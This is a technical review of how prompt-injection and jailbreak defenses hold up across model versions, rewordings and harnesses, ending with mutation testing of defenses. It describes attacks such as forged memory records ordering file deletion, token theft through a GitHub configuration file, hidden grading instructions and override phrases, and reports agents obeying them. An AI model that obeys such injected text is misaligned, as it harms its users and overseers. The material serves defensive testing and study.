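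The results are less reassuring when counted by scenario. Without probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios on Opus 5, down from 23 on Opus 4.8. Shade had also trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, which can make a newer model look better than it is.

Attack success rates measured with a defense on can hide much larger changes in the model itself. According to VentureBeat, red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to test it) succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments, and in 0.5% with Anthropic's safeguards on. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 3.7% without the safeguards and zero with them. The rate fell by 27.8 percentage points without the safeguards, but by only 0.5 points with them. The figures for the two models come from separate system cards,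 so changes to the test may account for part of the difference.

Many defenses are tested only while switched on, with no test without them for comparison. Willison (2026) describes an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a list of rules against injection in its prompt, that withstood 6,000 attacks by email. Willison takes the result as a sign that the labs' training has made such attacks much harder, and that may be right. But unless the same attacks are also run on the assistant without its rules, nobody can tell how much the rules contributed, or how much they would contribute on another model.

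### How resistance moves between versions

Newer models are often, but not always, more resistant to prompt injection. In the system card for Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, Anthropic reports that the model was less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, but more robust than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 across the settings it tested. VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the coding tests, among others.

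Anthropic adds that probes bring the complete system back in line with Opus 4.7, and that most of its own agent products use them by default. But VentureBeat points out that developers who build on the API get the model without these safeguards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related objection, that a patch applied at deployment does not obviously close a gap in the model. The relevant comparison for outside developers is between the two models without Anthropic's safeguards, and on that comparison the update made the model more vulnerable to injection.

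In the same update, the share of malicious coding requests that the model refused rose from 91.15% to 95.08%, while the share of malicious computer-use tasks it refused fell from 89.29% to 81.70%. Neither rate measures prompt injection, but they show why a team can't infer whether a defense still works from a general impression that the new model is safer.

Opus 5 reversed the loss. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5. The chance of succeeding in a single attempt fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use, and 1,130 attacks chosen from a public competition because they worked on several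 models.

OpenAI's models had much higher rates on the same benchmark. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 20.8% on GPT-5.5 and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. On the other two, Terra and Luna, it was 30.4% and 43.9%. Moving from GPT-5.5 to Sol would therefore have changed resistance very little, while moving to Luna would have more than doubled the success rate. The comparison between companies is less exact because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested the others through public endpoints that may include some.

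The ranking also depends on the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the average ASR was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, the reverse of their order on Gray Swan's benchmark. A public ranking can help a team choose which models to try, but it can't replace running the team's own attacks.

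OpenAI's earlier figures include a decline in robustness to known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. VentureBeat reports that the company's score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the ASR rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, more than eighteenfold.

Figures from different reports are a poor basis for such comparisons, even when they come from one company. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious coding requests. In July, after changes to the evaluation, it reported 89.42% for the same model and 89.00% for Opus 5. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Opus 4.8's May figure would suggest a drop of about six points, but the two July figures differ by less than half a point.

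Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The same can happen to a team's own suite. If almost none of its stored attacks succeed with the defense off, turning the defense on can't lower the success rate by a measurable amount.

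### A newer model that did worse on jailbreaks

The clearest recent case of a newer version doing worse concerns jailbreaks, not prompt injection. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. Franco ran two automated methods in full on all three models: a tree search, which repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the model's answers, and a persuasion method, which rephrases it once. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

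Across both methods, the ASR was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from persuasion, where the ASR rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. With tree search, it rose from 5.02% to 8.75%. A suite containing only tree search would have detected a regression but missed the larger increase under persuasion.

Some of the rise may come from the attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using a newer model to write the attacks and a changed program to guide the tree search. The judges and the harmful requests stayed the same, but the 8.19% reflects a new attacker as well as a new model. The result also doesn't carry over directly to prompt injection, where the injected request may be harmless in itself, like adding jam to a shopping list, and the model has to notice who is asking.

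### The same defense on different models

The figures so far describe the models' own resistance. Several studies have also tested whether a defense text has the same effect on different models, using identical wording on each.

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, studied an essay-grading system that students attack by hiding instructions in their essays that demand a high score. The defense is a prompt that tells a model to check the text for such instructions. An automated process using GPT-4.1-mini improved the attack prompts and defense prompts in turn for eight rounds. The researchers then tested the final defense prompt on 143 real student submissions containing injections.

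On GPT-4.1-mini, it detected 84% of them. With the same wording, it detected 98% on Gemini-2.5-flash, but only 39% on the smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano. These are detection rates, so higher is better, and 100% minus the figure is not an ASR. The two small models raised no false alarms on 100 clean essays, to the nearest percent, so they seem to have become reluctant to flag anything.

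Part of the loss came from a mismatch between prompt and model. When Liu and colleagues ran the optimization on flash-lite itself, four rounds produced a prompt that detected 89% of the attacks, compared with 21% for the prompt carried over from GPT-4.1-mini after the same number of rounds. The new prompt also flagged 19% of the clean essays. On GPT-4.1-nano, the same procedure raised detection only from 7% to 34%, so the model's limited ability probably matters there as well. These results give a team whose defense fails on a new model a reason to try rewriting the prompt before giving up on it.

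A model can detect an injection and still be influenced by it. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) had models recommend wireless earbuds based on 40 documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction to promote a certain product. The instruction backfired on two Claude models. It reduced the share of trials in which the product reached the top two from 54% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6. In a variation where Opus 4.6 had to state whether each document contained an injection, it identified the injection every time, but the product still reached the top two in only 4% of trials.

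Paeng then added four different guardrail texts to the system prompt and ran 50 trials of each on both models. A text that worked perfectly would have brought the product back to its original rate:

| Guardrail text | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about injection | 20% | 6% |
| Warning about injection, plus criteria for judging products | 34% | 6% |
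| Criteria for judging products only | 36% | 22% |
| *Original rate, without the injection* | *54%* | *26%* |

The comparison is useful because both models start at 8%. Adding the injection warning and the criteria together raised the rate by 26 points on Opus and lowered it by two on Sonnet. The criteria alone helped on both models, recovering 28 of the 46 lost points on Opus and 14 of the 18 on Sonnet. The share recovered was larger on Sonnet, but with 50 trials per cell that difference is uncertain. The small differences between the other Sonnet rows could easily be due to chance.

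The table does not show ASRs, since the attacker wanted the product promoted and failed. On GPT-4o-mini, the same hidden instruction raised the product's rate from 17% to 40%. A regression suite that counts only promotion as a successful attack would therefore record the move from GPT-4o-mini to Opus 4.6 as a fix, even though a competitor could now plant the instruction to demote the product.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) come closer to an ordinary ASR comparison in *INFUSE*. They tested three prompt-level defenses on command-line agents, using five models from three developers. They chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which undefended agents were especially vulnerable, so the average ASR with no defense was 58.2%.

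The most effective defense was an instruction to follow only the task in brackets, repeated after every command's output. It reduced the average ASR to 14.3% and helped most on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, where the ASR fell by 68.6 points. Delimiters around each output, with a reminder not to obey the text inside, lowered the average by 32.5 points and helped on all five models. In the third defense, the model paraphrased each output in neutral language before acting on it. This lowered the average by 16.3 points but raised the ASR by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 on Qwen2.5-14B.

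The two increases are weak evidence that paraphrasing does harm. On both models, Nguyen and colleagues ran the defense on seven tasks and the undefended comparison on up to ten, so the two rates don't cover quite the same attacks. This difference is less likely to explain the large reductions.

The side effects also differed between models. The bracket defense raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and lowered it by 16.9 on Gemma-3-12B. A team that checks only the attack success rate after an update could keep a defense that now causes the model to complete fewer tasks.

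The October 2026 revision of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) no longer relies on what looked like the strongest example of a defense whose effect depends on the model, because the logs of the individual trials could not be found. The experiment gave a file-management assistant a forged memory record that ordered it to delete files. The original version reported that one prompt-level defense eliminated the problem on GPT-4.1-mini but barely helped on GPT-5.1, while a more general one did the reverse.

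A later check with 100 trials per cell covered five models. With a defense, the deletion rate fell from 100% to 1% on GPT-4.1-mini and was zero on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Pro. Defenses worked in all four cases, so these results don't restore the earlier contrast. Leong still recommends validating a defense on each model separately, which is sensible, but the evidence for doing so now comes more from the other studies.

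### What else changes along with the model

In a four-cell comparison, only the model and the defense should differ between cells. With agents, the harness often differs too. This is the program that gives the model its tools and feeds back the results. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in a simple harness, Mini-SWE-Agent, and repeated them in two commercial ones, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102, or 22.4%, succeeded again.

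This does not show that the commercial harnesses are four or five times safer. The replay included only attacks that had already worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, and attacks selected this way tend to do worse anywhere else. Some attacks that failed there might have worked in the other two, but nobody tried them. The agents also often failed at their ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, and an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to carry out an attack. Still, the drop is large enough that a team should not change its harness and model in the same comparison.

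Spending limits can also produce a false improvement. In *INFUSE*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR of the 19 models tested, at 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because many runs hit the cost limit and stopped early. A team that moves to a more expensive model but keeps the same budget per run could make the same mistake.

The new model may also not use the tool at all. Leong checked for this by including legitimate requests to delete files. In one message format, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview carried out none of 50 authorized deletions, so its ASR of zero in that format is not evidence of resistance. It carried out 26 of 50 when the format was changed to end the conversation with a user message. Every suite needs a few legitimate requests for the action the attacker wants, run on both models.

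The format can raise or lower the ASR, depending on the model. With one set of attacks, switching from a format that ended on a tool result to one that ended on a user message raised the deletion rate on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 19.2% to 54.8% and lowered it on GPT-4.1-mini from 28.8% to 5.2%. The two formats also differed in other ways, such as the number of turns. A new model often comes with a new programming interface, and a developer who adapts the code to that interface may change the format without thinking of this as a change to the defense.

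Finally, one model name can cover more than one system. OpenAI returns a "fingerprint" with some responses to identify the configuration that produced them. In one set of otherwise identical trials, Leong found that GPT-4.1 deleted the files in 16 of 74 trials under one fingerprint and in 1 of 126 under another. Testers can partly guard against this by repeating the old model's cells at the same time as the new model's, in mixed order, and saving the fingerprint when there is one. Reusing results from the last update avoids repeating those cells, but the old system may have changed since then.

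Leong also lists large changes over time, such as GPT-5.4's fall from 100% in July to zero in August. But the test script and the prompt wording changed between those dates, so the fall can't be attributed to the model.

### How much this shows about successive versions

Comparisons between different models are only indirect evidence of how a defense holds up across versions of one model. *AEGIS* moved a prompt between large and small models and between two companies. *The Injection Paradox* compared two sizes of Claude from the same generation, and *INFUSE* compared models as different as Gemma and GPT-4o-mini. A new version usually shares more with its predecessor, including much of its training, than these models share with each other, so a defense may well carry over better between versions. But developers now train each version specifically to resist injection, which could make an old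 warning unnecessary sooner than a comparison between companies would suggest.

Direct evidence is scarce. None of these studies ran all four cells for a prompt-level defense on two successive versions of a model. The nearest result is an old one from Hines and colleagues. Their warning noticeably lowered the ASR on text-davinci-003 but hardly changed it on the newer GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Anthropic has described how it removed a safeguard from Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code used to add a reminder to the contents of every file it opened, telling the model to consider whether the file was malicious. The reminder was meant to prevent misuse, such as requests to improve malware, rather than injection, but like a prompt-level defense it consisted only of text. Anthropic tested whether the reminder still measurably improved security and began removing it for models where it did not.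 By the release of Opus 4.8, it no longer helped any model in Claude Code, and Anthropic deleted it.

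## What rewording the attack or the defense does

A team can also keep the model fixed and reword either the stored attacks or the defense. Published experiments on reworded attacks have produced conflicting results about how much wording matters, and there are few experiments on reworded defenses.

### Writing the paraphrases

Testers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and the instructions they give it affect the result. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash for five versions of each attack that kept the intent, varied the vocabulary, sentence order and framing, and avoided the original's trigger words. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten versions of each attack that kept the goal but varied the phrasing, the section order and the harmless text around the injected instruction.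 Maiorano's instructions make the test much harder for a defense that looks for particular words.

Paraphrases from one model and one prompt often share a style, so a test may measure the effect of that style rather than the effect of rewording in general. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, reduced this risk by using six kinds of English rewording. A program inserted typing errors in one version, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote four in set styles (new vocabulary, terse, long and polite, casual), and a person wrote the sixth before seeing any of the model's. Gemini also translated each text into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

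### Checking that the meaning survived

If a paraphrase loses the attacker's goal, the attack will fail and the suite will count the failure as a success for the defense. Suppose, in the invented cooking example, that the paraphrasing model turns the hidden instruction to add jam to the shopping list into a remark that scones go well with jam. Jam stays off the list, but not because of the site's warning.

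A program can catch some of these errors. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) required every name, amount, file name, address and identifier to appear unchanged in the paraphrase, and a checker rejected any version that dropped one. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had similar rules and also banned language that added urgency, permission or scope. Two judge models from different developers then compared each version with the original, and one of them read the translations after a model had translated them back into English. People read all 580 versions in the original plan, rejected none and repaired one. Nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so for those 116 versions they relied on the judges and the back-translations.

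Other studies checked their paraphrases less thoroughly. Maiorano read 15 of 300. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept only paraphrases that scored at least 0.9 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. This score is easy to compute, but it can stay high when a paraphrase drops a "not" and reverses an instruction.

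The team can also check each paraphrased attack by running it with the defense off. If the attack fails then too, its failure with the defense on is no evidence that the defense works.

A reworded defense can't be checked this way, because its effect is what the experiment measures. The team can instead list the rules in the original text and confirm that each new version contains all of them. Suppose the cooking site's warning tells the assistant to ignore any instructions to an AI that appear in a recipe, and a colleague shortens this to "ignore instructions in the recipe". The shorter version also covers the recipe's own steps, so it could stop the assistant from summarizing them properly.

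### Separating wording from chance

Results vary between identical runs, so even a perfect paraphrase can seem to have an effect. Sharma and colleagues controlled for this in their experiment. They tested five defenses that allow or refuse an agent's tool calls, giving each defense thousands of calls that were either necessary or unnecessary for tasks in AgentDojo. Their score is the share of unnecessary calls that the defense allows, weighted by how much harm each call could do. It is not an ASR, and lower is better.

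They then ran each defense twice more, once with identical input and once with Claude Sonnet 5's paraphrase of the user's request. The wording effect is the movement in the paraphrase run minus the movement in the repeat run:

| Defense | First run | Repeat run | Paraphrase run | Wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission Assistant** | 8.10% | −1.93 | −1.45 | +0.48 |
| **CaMeL** | 8.95% | −0.69 | −2.97 | −2.28 |
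| **Progent** | 10.26% | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| **AC4A** | 11.13% | +2.51 | +4.72 | +2.21 |
| **Claude Code's auto mode** | 30.09% | +0.73 | −1.21 | −1.94 |

*The last three columns are in percentage points.*

Permission Assistant's score improved by 1.45 points with the paraphrase, but it changed by more than that in a repeat run with unchanged wording, so the paraphrase may not have caused the improvement. For AC4A, the difference between identical runs accounts for more than half of the paraphrase's apparent effect.

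The subtraction does not remove chance variation, however. If B is the score in the first run, R in the repeat run and P in the paraphrase run, then

(P − B) − (R − B) = P − R.

The first run cancels out, so the wording effect is the difference between two single runs, each with its own noise. Sharma and colleagues also ran each defense a third time on identical input. AC4A scored 9.62% in that run, compared with 13.64% in the first repeat. Using the third run as the control would have raised AC4A's wording effect from 2.21 to 6.23 points.

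It is better to estimate the score's normal variation from all the unchanged runs, then check whether the paraphrase run falls outside that range. With only three unchanged runs, another run has to land about five standard deviations from their mean to be surprising at the 5% level, assuming roughly normal variation. None of the five paraphrase runs is more than about 3.5 standard deviations away. The results are therefore compatible with no wording effect, although a test this small could easily miss a modest one. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that the scores do not depend on how the tasks were phrased. They reworded the user's request, not an attack or a defense, so a team testing injection can use their method but cannot assume that the result applies to attacks or defenses.

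Subtracting the changes that occur by chance works better for counts of changed verdicts. Demirkiran and Ernstberger studied guards, models that check each tool call before an agent makes it, and counted how many verdicts flipped between the original and the reworded version. Flips in both directions add to the count, so they can't cancel as opposite changes can in an average score, and the number of flips that occur by chance serves as the baseline to subtract.

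The baseline was a placebo, the original text with a space added at the end and double spaces reduced to single ones. The guard gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo and 12.4% to 14.9% under the six English rewordings. Without the placebo, the guard would have looked highly sensitive to wording.

The placebo can also reveal instability that a repeat run would miss. The guard TS-Guard ran with random sampling turned off, so repeating the same input should have changed little or nothing, but the placebo flipped 4.5% of its verdicts. A team whose model gives stable answers on repeat runs still needs a trivial edit as a control, or it may attribute changes to the new wording that an extra space could have caused.

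### When rewording an attack defeats a filter

Maiorano sent 60 attacks and their 300 paraphrases to small test servers with different defenses. One server had only a keyword filter, which refused any request that matched one of eight text patterns. Among jailbreaks, it blocked 4 of the 20 originals (20%) but only 5 of the 100 paraphrases. Among attempts to extract the system prompt, it blocked 2 of the 8 originals (25%) and none of the 40 paraphrases.

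The filter is code that compares characters, not a prompt-level defense. The paraphrasing model had instructions to avoid the trigger words such a filter looks for, so a drop was almost inevitable. The result is a good argument against relying on keyword filters. It doesn't show how well a warning that a model reads would work against reworded attacks, because a model may recognize the same request in other words.

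The counts are also small. Maiorano gives p-values of 0.04 for jailbreaks and 0.02 for prompt extraction, but these treat five paraphrases of one attack as five independent attacks. If each original attack is counted once, the prompt-extraction result comes from two attacks that the filter caught before rewording and missed afterwards. If rewording were equally likely to help or hurt the filter, both changes would hurt it a quarter of the time.

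Paraphrases with a changed meaning could create the drop, though Maiorano argues that they could only exaggerate it. The filter would also pass harmless paraphrases, so if most of the paraphrases had become harmless, the same drop would appear without any attack getting through. Reading more than 15 of them could have ruled this out.

Maiorano repeated the test with Gemini-2.5-Flash behind the same filter and got identical block rates, which suggested that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. But the test counted a request as blocked only if the reply contained a preset refusal phrase or the server returned an error code, so it would have missed refusals that Gemini worded differently.

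An earlier version of the experiment had a bigger measurement error. Two servers seemed to block 98 to 100% of attacks, but they had a limit of five requests per second. The test program exceeded it, so they refused nearly everything regardless of content. When Maiorano slowed the program down, one of these servers blocked nothing, and the other blocked 10% of the originals and 2% of the paraphrases. Repeating the test at the original speed would have produced the same wrong figure, but sending harmless requests at that speed would have revealed the error, because the servers would have refused those too.

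### When rewording an attack changes nothing

Isbarov and colleagues found no effect of paraphrasing. They tested injection in live GitHub workflows, where an AI agent automatically reviews code that outsiders propose. Nearly all their attacks had either worked in all five runs or failed in all five, and they wanted to know whether this consistency depended on the exact wording.

The researchers chose two attacks, one that tries to make the agent overlook a security flaw and one that tries to steal an access token. They tested each attack in two places: the description of the proposed change, and CLAUDE.md, a configuration file that the agent loads as trusted instructions. They wrote ten paraphrases for each combination of attack and location and ran each paraphrase once against Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 paraphrases in the configuration file succeeded and all 20 in the description failed,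 matching the results for the original wordings.

The test covers only one model and one workflow, and ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. But the difference between the two locations is far too large to be due to chance. Where the text arrived decided the outcome, and no wording that Isbarov and colleagues tried made it succeed in the wrong location.

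Models also differ in how they respond to reworded attacks. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that, across a set of paraphrases of a one-sentence injection against payment agents, a Flash-Lite model acted on the injection in 73.3% of trials and Claude 3 Haiku in 30%. A team that tests paraphrases on one model snapshot therefore has to run them again on the next.

Stock attack phrases may not be the strongest ones. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) compared plain injected instructions with versions that added an urgent marker, a standard order to disregard earlier instructions, or both. It also tested a conversational paraphrase without such override language. For each case, it averaged five calls per condition. The injection's effect barely changed in most cases but fell considerably in a minority, especially when the standard order was added. A test suite full of such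 phrases could therefore make a defense look stronger than it is.

### Rewording compared with translation

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's main result is that guards react more to a change of language than to a change of wording. They took 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo runs, each labeled safe or unsafe, and reworded only the user's request, leaving the tool calls, the agent's earlier reasoning and any injected text unchanged.

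Averaged over the six English rewordings, no general-purpose guard flipped more than 1.4 percentage points above its placebo rate. Some guards built specifically to check agents were more sensitive, but all four of them moved at least twice as much under translation:

| Guard | English rewording | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| **ShieldAgent** | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| **AgentDoG** | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| **TS-Guard** | 1.4 | 3.4 |
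| **Safiron** | 1.3 | 2.9 |

*Flipped verdicts in percentage points above the placebo rate.*

A verdict can flip without the guard missing an attack. With English rewording, the only significant drop in the share of unsafe steps blocked was 1.3 points, for gpt-oss-120b with terse requests. Translation caused larger drops in some small guards. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the share fell by 3.1 points with German requests and 7.4 points with Amharic ones. Larger open models tended to block more safe steps instead.

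The averages also hide some very large changes. When one hotel request was in Turkish, the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92%. A team should look at the results for each reworded text, not only the average.

At the other extreme, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed at most one of its 3,660 verdicts under each rewording or translation of the user's request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran it with the request removed, and it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. The guard could decide these tasks without the request, so the request's wording could hardly matter, and the stable verdicts are weak evidence of robustness. A reworded defense needs the same check. If five versions of a warning give the same ASR, the warning may be robust or it may have no effect, and distinguishing the two requires a run without the warning.

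The translation result has two limits for injection testing. Only the trusted request was translated, so a guard often saw a Turkish or Amharic request next to the agent's English restatement of it. Several guards flipped more often on steps with such a restatement, so some of the effect may come from the mismatch. In live use, the agent's reasoning might change language too. More importantly, a result from translating the trusted request doesn't show that translated attacks get past a defense more often.

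*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found no simple pattern in how translation affected the attack. The injection succeeded in 80.6% of English trials, all German, Spanish and Japanese ones, and 44.4% of Russian ones. The oracle, the program that scored the responses, relied on an English word list and disagreed with a panel of readers on 52 of 2,391 responses. In 51 of those, it missed a success that the panel counted, mainly because the responses were not in English. A team that adds translated attacks has to check that its oracle can score responses in other languages, or the attacks may look weaker than they are.

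### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether a keyword filter or a language model reads the reworded text. A keyword filter looks for exact characters, so a paraphrase without them gets through. A language model can recognize the same meaning in many wordings, at least in a language it handles well, which would explain why English rewording changed most guards' results so little. In the GitHub workflows, the configuration file affected the outcome more than any phrasing did.

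The measured effect of rewording also depends on how often the original attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds almost every time, a somewhat less persuasive version will usually succeed too, and if it almost never works, a somewhat more persuasive version will usually still fail. Isbarov and colleagues tested only attacks at these two extremes, so their experiment could detect a large effect of wording but not a small one. Attacks that succeed about half the time would have been more informative.

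The paraphrases also differed in purpose. Maiorano's had to avoid trigger words, while most of the others only varied the style. An adaptive attacker would keep rewriting until an attack worked.

This explanation fits the results but is untested, because none of these experiments varied one factor while holding the others constant. If it is right, a warning that lists specific attack phrases should be more fragile than one that describes what the assistant may do with retrieved text. A team can test this on its own application by adding paraphrases of attacks that currently succeed some of the time.

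### Rewording the defense

*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) comes closest to a direct test, in a study of jailbreaks of models that read images. It examines a defense in which one prompt has a model recover a request hidden in encoded form and another has it decode the request, so that a safety check can screen the result. The study compared three wordings of these prompts on Qwen2.5-VL, with nine attacks and 100 harmful behaviors for each.

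Results had drifted by up to 11 points between earlier runs, so the experiment ran the original wording again alongside the new ones. The original wording gave the same ASR as before, 45%. The second wording lowered it to 28%, and wording made more difference than any other setting in the paper's tests. But the share of harmless requests that the system refused rose from 63.5% to 78.5%, which a team measuring only the ASR would have missed. The paper calls the new wording stricter, so it may not count as a paraphrase.

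Park and colleagues paraphrased system prompts that were not defenses. Each prompt gave Llama-2-13B one of five personality traits, and GPT-4o wrote ten paraphrases of each. The attack was a fixed jailbreak for each of 50 harmful requests, and the temperature was zero:

| Trait in the prompt | ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, ten paraphrases | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Openness** | 38% | 46.8% | 4.5 |
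| **Neuroticism** | 22% | 36.8% | 6.8 |
| **Extraversion** | 18% | 34.8% | 7.9 |
| **Conscientiousness** | 14% | 20.0% | 7.4 |
| **Agreeableness** | 6% | 18.4% | 6.8 |

Park and colleagues emphasize that the order of the traits stayed the same, so the meaning of a prompt had a consistent effect. For a team that maintains one prompt, the ASR levels matter more than the order. The paraphrases had a higher average ASR than the original for every trait, by about 12 points overall. If rewording only added random variation, the paraphrases should have averaged lower than the original for some traits. GPT-4o's paraphrases may have shared some feature that the originals lacked, which would be a reason to include paraphrases by people or other models. Park and colleagues did not repeat the experiment, although setting the temperature to zero should have limited chance variation.

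Helm, Liu and Yang report a much larger spread in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026). They ran 2,622 prompts, most of them jailbreaks, against one small model, Gemma-3-4B, with each of 100 system prompts. The ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. With that many attacks per system prompt, sampling error is only about one percentage point, so chance can't explain the range.

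But the 100 system prompts differ in content, not just in wording. Another model wrote them in six categories, including safety rules, tone, personas and subject areas, so their results should differ too. The main scoring method may have widened the range further. It counted a reply as a successful attack if it was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases. A prompt that sets an unusual tone could lead the model to refuse in other words, and this method would count that refusal as a successful attack.

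Helm and colleagues also tested whether one defense text works under different system prompts. The defense was a worked example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's message. For each of 21 system prompts, they tried 100 such examples and picked the one that lowered the ASR most. The same example was best for 10 of the 21. When they moved the chosen examples to other system prompts, the chosen examples did better than random ones on 91% of those prompts. A defense text can therefore keep much of its effect when the prompt around it changes, at least on this model and against jailbreaks.

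None of these experiments compared the ASR of the same attacks on the same model across several wordings of a prompt-injection defense with the same rules. The guardrail texts in *The Injection Paradox* had different effects, but they also gave the model different instructions. The usual effect of rewording an injection warning without changing its rules is therefore unknown.

A team can run the missing experiment on its own warning. The cooking site could try its 200 attacks on one snapshot three times with the original warning, once with each of four rewordings, and once with no warning. It should mix the order of these 1,600 runs so that drift over time affects all versions equally. The three repeats with the original warning show the normal variation, and the runs without it show whether the warning has any effect for rewording to change. The site should also test each reworded version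 on the same set of ordinary recipe requests, in case it lowers the ASR by making the assistant refuse more of everything. Holm's method limits the risk of a false alarm across the four comparisons with the original.

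## Mutation testing: breaking the defense on purpose to grade the suite

When a regression suite shows no change after an update, either nothing changed or the suite contains no attack that could have revealed the change. A team can find out which is more likely by deliberately weakening its defense and rerunning the suite. Software engineers call this mutation testing, which *MILE* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2024) dates to the 1970s.

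### Mutants, kills and the mutation score

In ordinary software, the tester makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the test suite on every mutant. If at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, the suite kills the mutant. Otherwise the mutant survives.

The invented cooking site's function for converting ounces to grams multiplies by 28.35 and rounds to the nearest gram. Its only test checks that 8 ounces converts to 227 grams. A mutant that divides by 28.35 returns zero, so the test kills it. A mutant that multiplies by 28.4 also returns 227 grams and survives. The suite is missing a test that would kill it, such as one for 100 ounces, where the original returns 2,835 grams and the mutant returns 2,840. A third mutant swaps the order of the multiplication. It always gives the same answer as the original,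 so no test can kill it, and testers call it an equivalent mutant.

The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that are not equivalent. Here it is 1 out of 2, or 50%, and adding the 100-ounce case raises it to 100%. The denominator is hard to determine because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

Real faults are often bigger than one wrong constant. Mutation testing therefore assumes that tests good enough to catch small faults will also catch larger ones, because larger faults are combinations of small ones. This assumption is called the coupling effect.

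### Do mutants resemble real faults?

For code that people write, there is fairly good evidence that test suites that kill more mutants also tend to find more real faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found this link. It was stronger than the link between finding faults and executing more lines or branches.

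Their own experiment, on code written by language models, gave a different result. They collected faulty programs from five models, discarded the faults that almost any test would reveal, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task, for a total of 6,066. They then drew test suites that were as thorough as possible by one of three standards. Suites that killed every mutant their test pool could kill triggered 32.2% of the faults. Suites that executed every reachable line triggered 32.9%, and suites that took every reachable branch triggered 38.9%. (The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a marginal lead for mutation testing.) Selecting hard faults lowers all three figures but doesn't explain why mutation testing had no advantage. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that models make different kinds of mistakes from people.

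The suites triggered many more faults than they detected. They detected only 1 to 2% of the faults, because the expected answers in the tests, which a model had also written, were mostly wrong. A mutation score based only on whether outputs differ doesn't reveal this problem. An injection suite can have the same problem if a faulty oracle records a successful attack on a weakened defense as a failed attack.

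Weakened prompts are a third kind of fault, and neither result may apply to them. The safest mutants to choose are those that copy changes a team has made or nearly made.

### Precedents in security

The closest precedent for mutating a prompt-level defense is mutating an access-control policy, the rules that determine who may read or change which records. A tester changes a "deny" to a "permit", or drops a condition from a rule, and checks whether any test request now gets a different decision. Both kinds of protection are editable text, but ordinary code enforces an access-control policy exactly as written, so one well-chosen request is enough to expose the change. A model may follow a weakened warning on most runs and ignore the original on a few, so a single run may not expose a change to the prompt.

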